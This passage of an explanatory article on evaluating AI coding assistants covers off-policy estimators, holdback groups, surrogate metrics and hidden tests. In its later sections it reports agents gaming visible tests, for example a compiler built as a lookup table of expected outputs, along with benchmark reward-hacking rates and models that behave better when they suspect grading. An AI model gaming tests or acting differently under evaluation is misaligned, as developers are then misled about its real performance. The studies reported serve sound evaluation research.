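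Language models often have this problem because their decoding is nearly deterministic. If a model always picks the most probable next word, the same input always produces the same output, and every other output has a propensity of zero. A little randomness doesn't help much. If the old policy had shown B only 0.1 percent of the time, a log of 1,000 decisions would have a 37 percent chance of containing no B at all. If the log contained one B, that decision would have a weight of 800, and the effective sample size would be 1.6.

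*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes a partial remedy for deterministic rules. If a rule shows B whenever a score exceeds 25 percent, requests that score just above and just below 25 percent are nearly alike but received different options. Comparing them helps estimate the effect of B near the cutoff, but not at a score of 5 percent. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori and Ushiku, 2026) uses logs from other settings, such as another country or type of device, where the missing option may have been available. An assistant's developers could do the same with logs from another code editor, but they would need evidence that its users react similarly.

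### Long outputs and multi-step agents

The example has only two options, but a language model chooses among an immense number of possible texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is also a product, with one factor per token. A text of 200 tokens gets a weight of about 17,000 if the new model makes every token 5 percent more probable than the old one did, and about 0.00004 if it makes every token 5 percent less probable.

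The effective sample size also falls sharply as outputs get longer. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the weights average 1. Under a normal approximation, the effective sample size is about 37 percent of the number of logged outputs when each is 100 tokens long, but only about 0.7 percent at 500 tokens, which is below Owen's limit.

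Researchers who train language models on old data avoid these products. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice of weighting each token separately, and *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes weighting each turn of an agent's work. Both make training steadier, but token-level weighting is an approximation, so it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of how often users would accept a new model's outputs.

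For agents, the weights multiply over every action in a task. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks, which included online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. The paper also compared each estimator's ranking of policies with the ranking from their real results, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means the reverse order. IPS averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. The self-normalized estimator averaged 0.48, but in some cases a single logged task had nearly all the weight, and rounding errors accounted for some of its high scores.

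Liu and colleagues' own method, which learns a simulator from old logs, averaged 0.82. The agent picks an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the task ends. A separate component predicts the reward, so the method needs no weights. The result is promising but preliminary. Five of the six tests ranked only five policies, each a mixture of the same agent and random actions, and one confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The study also didn't test whether the estimated success rates are accurate, which a good ranking doesn't guarantee.

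### Users who change

All three estimators assume that users will react to an option under the new policy as they did under the old one. In the example, users saw B in only one of every ten requests. If they saw it in eight of every ten, they might notice how often it is wrong. If acceptance of B then fell from 45 to 30 percent, the new policy's acceptance rate would be 30.7 percent, which is lower than the old policy's. No one could have predicted this drop from the old log.

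Users can also distort a log by choosing the model themselves. Suppose programmers pick one assistant for easy repositories and another for hard ones. The second assistant will have more failures in the log even if it is better. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a way around this:

1. Choose the model at random for a small group of requests and record the outcomes.
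2. Use these outcomes to learn how good each kind of output is in each context.
3. Rerun every candidate model on stored requests, and score the new outputs with what was learned in the previous step.

The small experiment and the replay together are provably enough to determine each model's value, as long as the replayed outputs resemble those in the experiment. The large log is optional and only reduces noise. The proof covers single exchanges, not long conversations in which the user's replies influence the next output.

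Their coding benchmark also shows why the choice of outcome matters. It scored patches for real software bugs on whether they fixed the bug and on their size, focus and location. Size, focus and location explained 35 percent of the variation in scores when the score ignored whether the bug was fixed, and 8 percent when fixing the bug had full weight. The method that relied on these features was among the best in the first case and fell well behind in the second. The logs and the experiment were simulated from a fixed pool of patches, and Jin and Syrgkanis advise developers to confirm any release decision with a live randomized trial.

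### Methods that avoid text probabilities

Evaluating a simpler decision can avoid tiny text probabilities. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action, because there are far fewer prompts than possible outputs. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated decisions such as how often a deployed health coach should use its tools. Heavy tool use for everyone gave the highest average reward in the logs, but it harmed users with low literacy and high self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability), on both objective measures and satisfaction. The researchers had to reconstruct the propensities, which may have biased these results, but the case supports Ziegler and colleagues' advice to break figures down by user group.

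*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) evaluates whole responses without using their probabilities. It starts with human-rated responses from an old model and unrated responses from a new one. AI judges score both sets. The method averages the judges' scores for the new responses, then corrects this average by the difference between human and AI ratings on the old ones. The correction gives more weight to old responses that resemble the new ones in meaning, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text).

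In one test, the researchers estimated how often people preferred GPT-4, now an old model, to its competitors. The method's average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for a doubly robust estimator and 12.4 for a similar correction without the new weights. The advantage depended partly on the embeddings. When the researchers represented texts by word counts instead, the method's error rose to 11.4 points, slightly above the doubly robust estimator's 10.5.

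The method assumes that AI judges make similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. This is risky when developers are looking for failures, because a correct date function and one that gets leap years wrong may differ by a single character. Liu and colleagues trained their own representation for their simulator because two texts can have similar embeddings even if one contains a "not" that reverses the meaning. The human ratings in the GPT-4 test were preferences, so even an accurate estimate would not show how often the model was right.

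### Why Cursor prefers fresh data

Cursor avoids much of the mismatch between old and new policies by collecting data from the current model. Jain explains that Tab's training method calculates which change to the model would raise the average reward, and that this calculation works only with suggestions from the model being trained. After an update, the existing data come from the previous model, so Cursor releases the new one and collects new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

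Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for Composer's five-hour cycle. Even with fresh data, the training signal is noisy and requires large batches. They expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of over-optimization. They don't report an experiment comparing fresh and older data.

Fresh data remove the need for large weights, but they don't make acceptance a better measure of quality.

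### When a small live experiment is better

Developers can use the effective sample size to decide between old logs and a live test. In the example, showing the new policy's choices on about 155 requests would give roughly the same precision as the 1,000 logged decisions. The test wouldn't depend on old propensities, and it would include any options missing from the log. If the new policy is safe to show, a live test this small is worth running. A live test is also the better choice when the model writes new text, when an agent takes many steps, or when the average weight is far from 1.

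Old logs are more useful when a failure could cause serious harm, or when developers have dozens of filters or rankings to compare. Developers can use the logs to discard the worst candidates and test only the best few on users. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar combination for agents, in which developers run live tests only on the highest-ranked policies and those hardest to tell apart.

Developers can also use a few live trials to fill the gaps in a log. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose these trials by minimizing a measure of mismatch:

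Ψ = Σ ν(a)²/q(a)

Here q(a) is the share of option a in the logs and live trials combined, and the sum runs over all options. In the example, Ψ is 0.2²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1 = 6.44, and dividing 1,000 by 6.44 gives the effective sample size of 155. Another 100 decisions by the old policy would raise the effective sample size to about 171. If developers instead ran 100 live trials that all showed B, B's share of the data would rise to 18 percent, Ψ would fall to 3.57, and the effective sample size would almost double, to 308.

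For an agent, the method counts combinations of situation and action, and takes into account that a trial can reach a situation only through the steps that lead there. It gave more accurate estimates than logs alone in two simulated environments and in a test with Waymo driving data. Li and colleagues did not test it on language models.

Comparing two policies in a live experiment takes more data than estimating the results of one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correctness from 29 to 22 percent, developers would need to review about 600 outputs from each policy.

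## Holdback groups for effects that take months

A live test on a few hundred requests can show whether a new version writes correct code more often this week, but not whether programmers will check that code less carefully in six months or abandon the assistant after too many bugs that surface late. To measure these slow effects, developers can keep a holdback group, a random set of users who stay on an older or unoptimized version while everyone else gets the updates.

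Most product tests are much shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It gives the typical length of an experiment as three days to three months. The platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, so they usually extrapolate from the short test. The evidence comes from companies such as Netflix, Pinterest and Booking.com, and the paper mentions chatbots only as a case where a similar problem may exist.

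### Setting up the group

The size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 60 percent of an assistant's users still use it after six months, and developers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. The main group is so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdback group, which needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² ≈ 19,000 users

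A product with a million users could therefore hold back 2 percent of them. Detecting half a point would take four times as many.

For a coding assistant, assigning whole teams is safer, because otherwise a programmer in the holdback group may edit code that a colleague's newer assistant wrote. Teammates tend to behave alike, so each person adds less information. With 20 people per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' outcomes, the required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 37,000.

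How long a holdback should last depends on how quickly users react. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users reaches half its long-run size after around a month. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test captures 29 percent of it, three months 88 percent and six months 98 percent. Some effects are slower. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. With a half-life of one month, they could have grown by at most a third over that period. The workshop paper gives no half-life for AI assistants, so six months is a starting guess.

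Developers must also decide what to freeze. If they freeze the model, its instructions and the display filter, the comparison measures everything the team has changed since. Part of the gap will then reflect general progress, because a frozen coding assistant soon lacks knowledge of new software libraries. To better isolate the effect of training on acceptance, developers can give the holdback group the same base model and interface as everyone else and leave only acceptance out of the reward, but this requires training a second model for every major update. In either design, both groups should get security and safety fixes.

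Developers must keep the holdback group's data out of the main model's training. Otherwise, these users' reactions will help optimize the version they are being compared with. Developers should mark the accounts before any log reaches the training pipeline, and keep their data out of reward models, filters, threshold tuning and the choice of prompts. Losing 2 percent of the data hardly affects the main model.

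The separation is harder if the holdback version keeps learning too. A version that learns from 2 percent of users may be worse simply because it has less data. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data this way can make a version behave differently in the experiment than it would after launch. Developers can avoid the problem by training the holdback version only on tests and paid reviewers' ratings, which don't depend on how many people use it.

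Finally, people in the holdback group have to keep using the old version even if it is worse. If 20,000 people have 100 sessions a month each, and the old version fails in 10 percent of sessions while the new one fails in 8 percent, the group will have 240,000 extra failed sessions in six months. The company also has to maintain and run the old version. The workshop's participants still thought that at least a few long experiments were often worth running, because a company can't validate its short-term predictions without them.

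### How often long-run results reverse

Most participants did not consider it a common problem for a change to help at first and harm later, or the reverse. Microsoft had reported in 2012 that it couldn't find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects often change in size, though. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily active users by 7 percent at first and by only 2.5 percent later.

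*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger comparison, using 1,098 test groups from 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. For each group, the researchers predicted the 63-day result from the first 14 days of data and compared the predicted conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) with the actual one. The two agreed about 95 percent of the time, and relying on the early predictions would never have led Netflix to launch a change that the 63-day data showed to be significantly harmful.

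Much of this agreement concerns changes with no measurable effect. About 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no difference" would have been right 79 percent of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, 65 percent would also have been launched based on the early predictions. Of the launches based on early predictions, 79 percent were supported by the 63-day results. The 95 percent figure may also be slightly too high. According to the paper, about 21 percent of the 63-day results and 13.5 percent of the early ones were significant, so the two disagreed in at least 7.5 percent of cases.

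The tests also lasted 63 days, and the outcome was an average over all of them, including the 14 used to make the prediction. The tests therefore provide little evidence about effects that take longer to appear.

Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", a random group of users whose feed was ranked with fewer quality terms. Switching off the terms for clickbait and ad farms had the biggest effect. After one month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions (items shown to users). After two years, it was less active overall, though the paper doesn't give a figure.

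YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Companies that looked only at early activity would have kept the clickbait on Facebook and rejected the improvement on YouTube.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that when Microsoft deliberately gave Bing users less relevant results, those users put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Worse results can raise a search engine's share of queries in the short term because people have to search more, as Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*.

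A reversal can happen when a change brings an immediate gain and a loss that builds up slowly. If a is the gain, b the eventual loss and h the time in which half the loss appears, the effect after time t is:

Effect(t) = a − b(1 − 2^(−t/h))

Suppose more persuasive answers immediately raise activity by 0.4 percent, but lost trust eventually lowers it by 1 percent, with half of that loss appearing in the first six months. The net effect is still +0.29 percent after one month, so the early data alone would look like a small, stable success. The effect reaches zero after 4.4 months and is −0.54 percent after two years.

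The low overall rate of reversals is also less reassuring for a team that launches whatever raises its short-term numbers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed changes would reverse, and 16 of them win their short test because they really raise the numbers at first. If 98 of the other 980 changes also win, 16 of the 114 launches, or 14 percent, will do harm in the long run.

Nobody knows how often reversals happen. The participants suspected that published reports exaggerate the rate, since reversals make interesting stories, but they acknowledged that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because companies reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Training an assistant on acceptance changes the content that users receive, so it resembles the cases where reversals cluster more than it resembles an average website test.

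### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

Netflix's early prediction is a surrogate, a short-term measure that developers use to predict a long-term outcome. Zhang and colleagues predicted each user's daily average over 63 days from the same measure on the first 14 days:

Prediction = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the user's value on day 1, Y₂ the value on day 2, and so on. The weights β come from the users' own history before the test or from another test. The predicted effect of a change is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The researchers call this an auto-surrogate because the prediction uses early values of the outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues report that a simple auto-surrogate, such as the effect on return visits in the first week, is often hard to improve on.

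The prediction is right only if the whole long-term effect of a change passes through the short-term measures. If it doesn't, developers can run into the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the surrogate and harms the outcome, although the two normally move together. In a simple linear model:

Long-run effect = γ × effect on the surrogate + effect by other routes

Suppose each extra percentage point of users who return in the first week normally adds half a point to the share returning after two months, so γ is 0.5. If daily reminders raise first-week returns by 4 points, the surrogate predicts a two-month gain of 2 points. But if the reminders also annoy people, and this separately lowers two-month returns by 3 points, the real effect is 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 point.

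One workshop participant described how a team can cause such a failure by trying to raise the surrogate metric. In past experiments, engagement at 7 days had predicted engagement at 60 days. A team that wants to raise the 7-day figure can send users a notification every seven days. This brings people back on day 7, but the figure no longer predicts 60-day engagement as it did when users came back for reasons that still applied later. If the team measures engagement on single days, the timing alone can raise the 7-day figure without raising the 60-day one, since notifications go out on days 56 and 63 but not on day 60.

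Surrogates can also make developers too confident. A prediction usually varies less than the outcome, so its confidence interval is narrower. That interval doesn't account for any change in the historical link between the surrogate and the outcome.

### Checking a surrogate after it becomes a target

Developers can test whether the link still holds by comparing predictions with new long-run results:

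1. Fit the surrogate on past randomized experiments and write down the formula.
2. Choose new long-run experiments that include changes teams made in order to raise the surrogate.
3. After the short period, record the predicted long-run effect and its standard error.
4. When the experiment ends, measure the actual effect on users whose data did not go into the prediction.
5. If the two differ by more than chance can explain, stop using the surrogate for that kind of change and return to long tests until a new one passes.

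For example, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.4, and six months later the measured effect is a loss of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6. The difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72, so it is about 3.5 standard errors from zero and the surrogate has failed. After a narrow miss, the surrogate should be tested again, because about one correct prediction in 20 will fall outside its 95 percent interval by chance.

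The first step works better with experiments than with ordinary usage records. People with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, so the two are correlated in ordinary records even if raising use this week wouldn't raise it next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions from ordinary records often missed the true long-term effects and sometimes had the wrong sign. But experiments are scarce, and a company needs at least as many long ones as its formula has components. A company with five long experiments can't learn 14 daily weights from experiments alone.

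The fourth step uses separate users because the same chance differences could otherwise affect both measurements. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiasts, its early and late results will both look good, even if the change did nothing. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) measured this problem in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The estimated payoff of a standard method was 0.562 when the same customers were used to make each decision and to measure its payoff, but 0.249 when different customers were used. A few experiments also dominated the results, so for the typical measure the whole archive was only about as informative as ten experiments.

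Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used the same kind of split at Netflix. For each of 123 past tests, they applied a launch rule to data from some of the users to pick a winner, then measured the winner's effect on the rest. They estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted the rule. The method can compare launch rules fairly, but only on the kinds of change that the old tests contain. If none of those tests had included weekly notifications, the method couldn't detect that such notifications break the link.

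A surrogate and a direct measurement of the outcome sometimes disagree. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows that the direct measurement should get more weight as the experiment grows, and the surrogate more weight when it has agreed more closely with the direct measurement in the past. The result from a large holdback group should therefore usually take precedence over a forecast from the first two weeks.

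A surrogate that predicts the direction of the long-term effect correctly on average can also get it wrong for some groups of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking the direction in each group separately. Its evidence comes from simulated tests on public data, but the check takes little extra work once a long experiment exists.

### Retention can mislead too

Most of these studies use activity or retention as the long-run outcome, and both measure usage rather than quality. Users may keep returning because their employer bought the assistant, notifications bring them back, or they have lost the habit of working without it. In OpenAI's tests, users were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A longer test might have shown them leaving, but it might equally have shown them growing attached to it.

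A short test can make the better version of a product look worse. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) finds that, in a theoretical model of a recommendation system, the version with better recommendations can lose a larger share of its users during a test, even though better quality goes with more users in the long run.

Retention can also become a target. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms set goals for their teams, usually over six to 12 months, based on how far users with the new features outperform a holdback group. This is sensible, but a team whose goal is higher retention than the holdback group has a reason to send more notifications. Developers should therefore audit random sessions from both groups and keep the results out of the teams' goals.

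Holdback groups also become less representative as they age. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed starting in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. By then, the gap reflected years of changes to the main feed. Sigerson and colleagues list how to separate the effects of such changes as an open problem, and their paper doesn't cover how to estimate the combined effect of many changes.

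Dmitriev and colleagues warn about several other faults in long experiments, including unstable cookies and survivorship bias. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser, and a user who deletes it may land in the other group. If a group loses 5 percent of its users this way each month, only 54 percent of the original users remain after a year. Assigning accounts instead of browsers largely prevents this. Survivorship bias arises when developers compare only the people who are still active. If a version drives away everyone it serves badly, the remaining users will look satisfied. Developers should count everyone they originally assigned, including those who left.

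### Using a holdback group to find an assistant's failures

Random assignment works the same way for an AI assistant as for a news feed, but early and late results may agree less often, and six months may not be long enough. Assistants also change faster than most products. With releases as frequent as Cursor's, a holdback comparison could show that something had gone wrong but not which release caused it.

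For failure detection, the group's main use is to show why a signal has weakened. Suppose that developers audit random sessions from both groups and calculate the share of failures that users reject:

| | Recall at the start | Recall after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback group, frozen version | 60% | 50% |
| Main group, trained on acceptance | 60% | 15% |

The holdback group's version did not change, so its 10-point drop must have causes other than the updates, such as different tasks, less careful users or stricter reviewers. If these affected both groups equally, the updates account for the other 35 points of the main group's drop. Without a holdback group, developers might attribute all 45 points to training. Because the holdback group contains only 2 percent of users, the audit has to oversample it heavily to find enough failures.

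The 35 points may have arisen because the model's mistakes became more convincing, or because users learned to trust the model and stopped checking. A method from advertising could separate these causes. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2015) describes a "post-period", in which both groups receive the same treatment after months of different ones. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from what users have learned.

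Developers could give both groups the current assistant and audit its failures again. Suppose the former holdback users rejected 35 percent of the failures and the main group still rejected 15 percent. Because both groups would be using the same model, the 20-point difference would come from the users, so making the model's mistakes easier to spot would solve only part of the problem.

A post-period gives no results until the main experiment is over. To get results sooner, Google ran a second experiment with the same new treatment but drew a new set of participants each day, so they had little time to adapt. Comparing them with long-term users of the treatment shows the learned effect while the main experiment is still running.

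Google found its post-period measurements reliable and repeatable for search ads. An assistant's users may react differently, because a sudden change of version is much more noticeable than a change in ads. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a novelty effect, in which people's desire to use a new technology fades. In the first days, former holdback users might accept more than usual because the version is new to them, or check more because it is unfamiliar. Developers could repeat the audit after a few weeks to see whether the gap lasts, although by then the former holdback users will have started to learn the same habits.

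## Hiding, rotating and down-weighting measures

A holdback group can show that a surrogate no longer works, but only after months. Developers can also try to keep a measure from losing its value by hiding it, replacing it from time to time, or giving it less weight than its past accuracy seems to justify. How well this works depends on whether people or a training algorithm is optimizing for the measure.

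### Secrecy against people and against training

Keeping a measure secret offers some protection against people gaming it, as long as they can't work out the measure from past decisions. For example, a product team that knows the next launch depends on complaints per session can move the complaint button into a submenu. The team has much less reason to do this if it doesn't know which measure will count.

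Keeping a measure secret from the model doesn't protect it from training unless developers also hold it out. Training makes outputs with a high reward more probable, so a model penalized for complaints will learn to avoid them even if nobody mentions complaints to it. Wahi points out that an optimizer can exploit a scorer's mistakes without representing them, by keeping the outputs that score well.

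Hiding tests from an agent helps when it could otherwise open the test file and copy the expected answers without trial and error.

### How a hidden measure leaks

A held-out measure can influence the model through launch decisions, and also when developers use its results to choose among versions saved during training or to tune the rule that selects outputs. Wahi warns that when an automated system rewrites prompts, test cases and expected answers can end up in the new prompt almost word for word. An average score reveals much less, but checking it repeatedly still leaks information. Wahi recommends restricting what the components that propose changes can see, and keeping a final test set untouched if the regular one has become part of development.

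Developers can check for some leaks with canaries, which are test items with deliberately wrong reference answers. A model that works honestly should rarely give the planted answer, so a match suggests it has seen the answer key. If an honest model gives the planted answer 2 percent of the time by coincidence, it will match one canary in a set of 50 on average, and the chance of five or more matches is about 0.3 percent. Five matches would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating, since the scoring software might be faulty. Developers should exclude canaries from the ordinary quality score, which would otherwise reward wrong answers.

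A model may also infer how developers will grade it, for example from a familiar benchmark or a task that looks too tidy to have come from a real user. If it then works more carefully than usual, the hidden score will be too high, even though nothing leaked. Developers can reduce this risk by calculating hidden measures on ordinary sessions after they end.

Changing the test data helps with only part of the problem. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents had two hours to speed up a server that runs a language model. They could call an evaluation script, but the final score used different random seeds, so they couldn't tune the server to the exact requests that would be scored. They still knew what kind of performance would count. A separate AI judge looked for tricks such as pre-written responses or a smaller model, and flagged 11 of 180 runs. New requests alone might not have exposed a smaller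 model, because it could have answered those faster too.

### Leaving people unsure which measure will count

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they didn't know which parts the examination would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when such deliberate vagueness is beneficial.

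In their model, an employer wants a worker to perform two tasks and benefits most if the worker neglects neither. Effort on one task is λ times as burdensome for him as effort on the other, and only he knows which is easier. He also dislikes risk. The employer can't observe effort, only a noisy measure of performance on each task, and pay rises in proportion to these measures.

If the employer announces equal weights, the worker puts all his effort into the easier task. An employer who knew which task was harder could solve this by paying λ times as much for it. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't solve it, because he may choose the one that pays more for the task he already finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such transparent contracts can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

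Under the opaque scheme, the employer commits to choosing at random which measure earns the full rate β. The other earns a smaller rate, kβ. The worker doesn't know the result when he chooses his efforts, so neglecting a task becomes a gamble. If k is 0 and he works on both tasks, the difference between his efforts is:

Effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = (log λ)/(rβ)

Here r measures how strongly he dislikes risk. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and r = 4, his efforts are about 0.23 and 0.19. With r = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.12. If r is below about 0.4, he ignores the harder task, as he would under equal weights.

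Under an opaque scheme, the employer must pay the worker more to accept the extra risk. A transparent contract is better if the employer knows which task is easier, the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or the employer doesn't value balance between the tasks enough. If the employer does value balance enough, the opaque scheme beats every transparent one in the model in some cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task. These results assume that pay is proportional to the measures, and a sufficiently complicated transparent contract could do better.

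A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes average reward, so it resembles a worker with no risk aversion (r = 0). If developers pick one of two measures at random to reward in each session, the average reward is the same as if they had weighted both equally. Random rewards therefore won't restrain training the way uncertainty can restrain a product team that fears a bad result. Developers could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which favors balance, but training would then optimize for both scores.

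### The evidence from health care

England's National Health Service scored its organizations on published, precisely defined indicators, and organizations gamed them. Ederer and colleagues recount that Bevan and Hood responded in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004 by calling for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". Bevan and Hood compared this to an exam whose questions students haven't seen, where the safest way to prepare is to cover the whole syllabus.

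The English experience supports the idea that organizations will exploit indicators they can predict. It doesn't show that unannounced measures lead to better care, because Bevan and Hood proposed them as a remedy for the problems with published indicators but didn't report a trial. American research that Ederer and colleagues also cite offers more direct evidence about the effects of transparency. Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that public report cards encouraged hospitals and doctors to avoid sick patients and reduced patients' welfare. But a report card affects a provider's reputation as well as revealing what is measured, so the harm may have come from the higher stakes.

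The examination is still a useful model for a product team, because students know the syllabus but not the questions. Managers could publish ten measures and wait until the team has submitted its final version before drawing the ones that count. The team would know what good work means but couldn't concentrate on a single number.

### Using a measure less than seems best

When developers can't hide a measure, they can rely on it less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why a decision-maker may get more accurate results by deliberately underusing data that people can manipulate.

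Suppose a company divides computing power among product teams according to a usage score, and wants each team's share to match its quality. Let η be a team's quality, γ its talent for gaming, x its score and y its allocation:

x = η + mβγ

y = βx + β₀

The company chooses β, the weight on the score, and a constant β₀. Teams game the score more when its weight is higher, and m describes how easy the score is to manipulate. Suppose that m is 1, and that quality and gaming talent are independent, each with a variance of 1. If the company sets β₀ correctly, the average squared difference between allocation and quality is:

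Error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of giving the score too little weight, and the second is the cost of gaming.

Before the score counts for anything, it equals quality, so the company's analysts recommend a weight of 1. Teams then start gaming the score. The analysts examine the new data and recommend 1/(1 + β²), where β is the current weight, which gives 0.5. Teams now have less to gain, so they game less, and the next recommendation is 0.8. If this continues, the weight settles at about 0.68, where the analysts recommend the weight already in use. But the weight with the smallest error is 0.59.

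| Weight on the score | Correlation between score and quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the available data, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which improves the data.

The company must then keep the weight at 0.59, even though its analysts will correctly report that 0.74 fits the current data better. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 if teams didn't react, but the error would rise to 0.37 once they did. This is why Frankel and Kartik stress commitment.

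The result holds only if teams differ in how much they game, because equal gaming would raise every score equally and leave the differences between teams intact. The company must also care mainly about quality. A higher weight may be better if it also values the talent that helps teams raise their scores, or wants to encourage the effort involved. Finally, the company needs enough influence for its choice to change behavior. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules and use the model to make a qualitative point, so 0.59 isn't a recommended setting for any real product.

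The closest equivalent in training is to give acceptance a smaller weight in the reward. This has an effect only if the reward includes other terms, such as test results or a penalty for moving away from the original model. If acceptance is the only term, halving its weight doesn't change which outputs get the highest reward. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for the measures that are easiest to manipulate. For a coding assistant, that would usually mean reducing the weight on acceptance before the weight on thorough tests.

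### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a measure that an optimizer can see with one that it can't. Coding agents were given 30 programs to build, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each program came with a written specification and visible tests that the agents could run repeatedly. Each visible test checked one feature, while the hidden tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test could require all three in one query. The gap between the two measures is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

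Agents typically passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for solutions. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. Gaps were larger for larger programs, with the 90th percentile rising about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only 21 percent of the variation.

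Individual programs show what the visible score concealed:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% |

The first compiler contained a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. The system had already produced the genuine compiler, but it selected the table because it had a higher visible score. Selecting by the hidden score would have produced the genuine compiler instead.

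Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and an unfinished program that contains no exploit can also pass simple tests and fail harder ones. The study had no comparison group of agents working without visible tests, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap optimization caused. Whatever the cause, the visible score was misleading for detecting failures.

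They also showed the agents tests that combined features, while keeping the original hidden tests hidden. The database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's rose by 25. Showing agents more of what matters can therefore improve the product, but developers still need hidden tests to check whether it has.

An earlier study by the same team, included with *SpecBench*, tested three models from late 2025 and measured their hacking rate, the share of attempts that improved the public score without improving the private one. The rate was 73.8 percent on 43 tasks of speeding up small GPU programs, where the public score was the speed of the program alone and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with it. It was 46.8 percent on ten algorithm problems, where the private score differed only in using more test cases.

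The GPU figure probably includes honest work that made little difference. If a program accounts for 1 percent of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by half a percent, which variation in the measurements could hide. Asking the agent to check itself for reward hacking after each public improvement lowered the rate from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on the GPU tasks but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on the algorithm problems.

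### How to rotate measures

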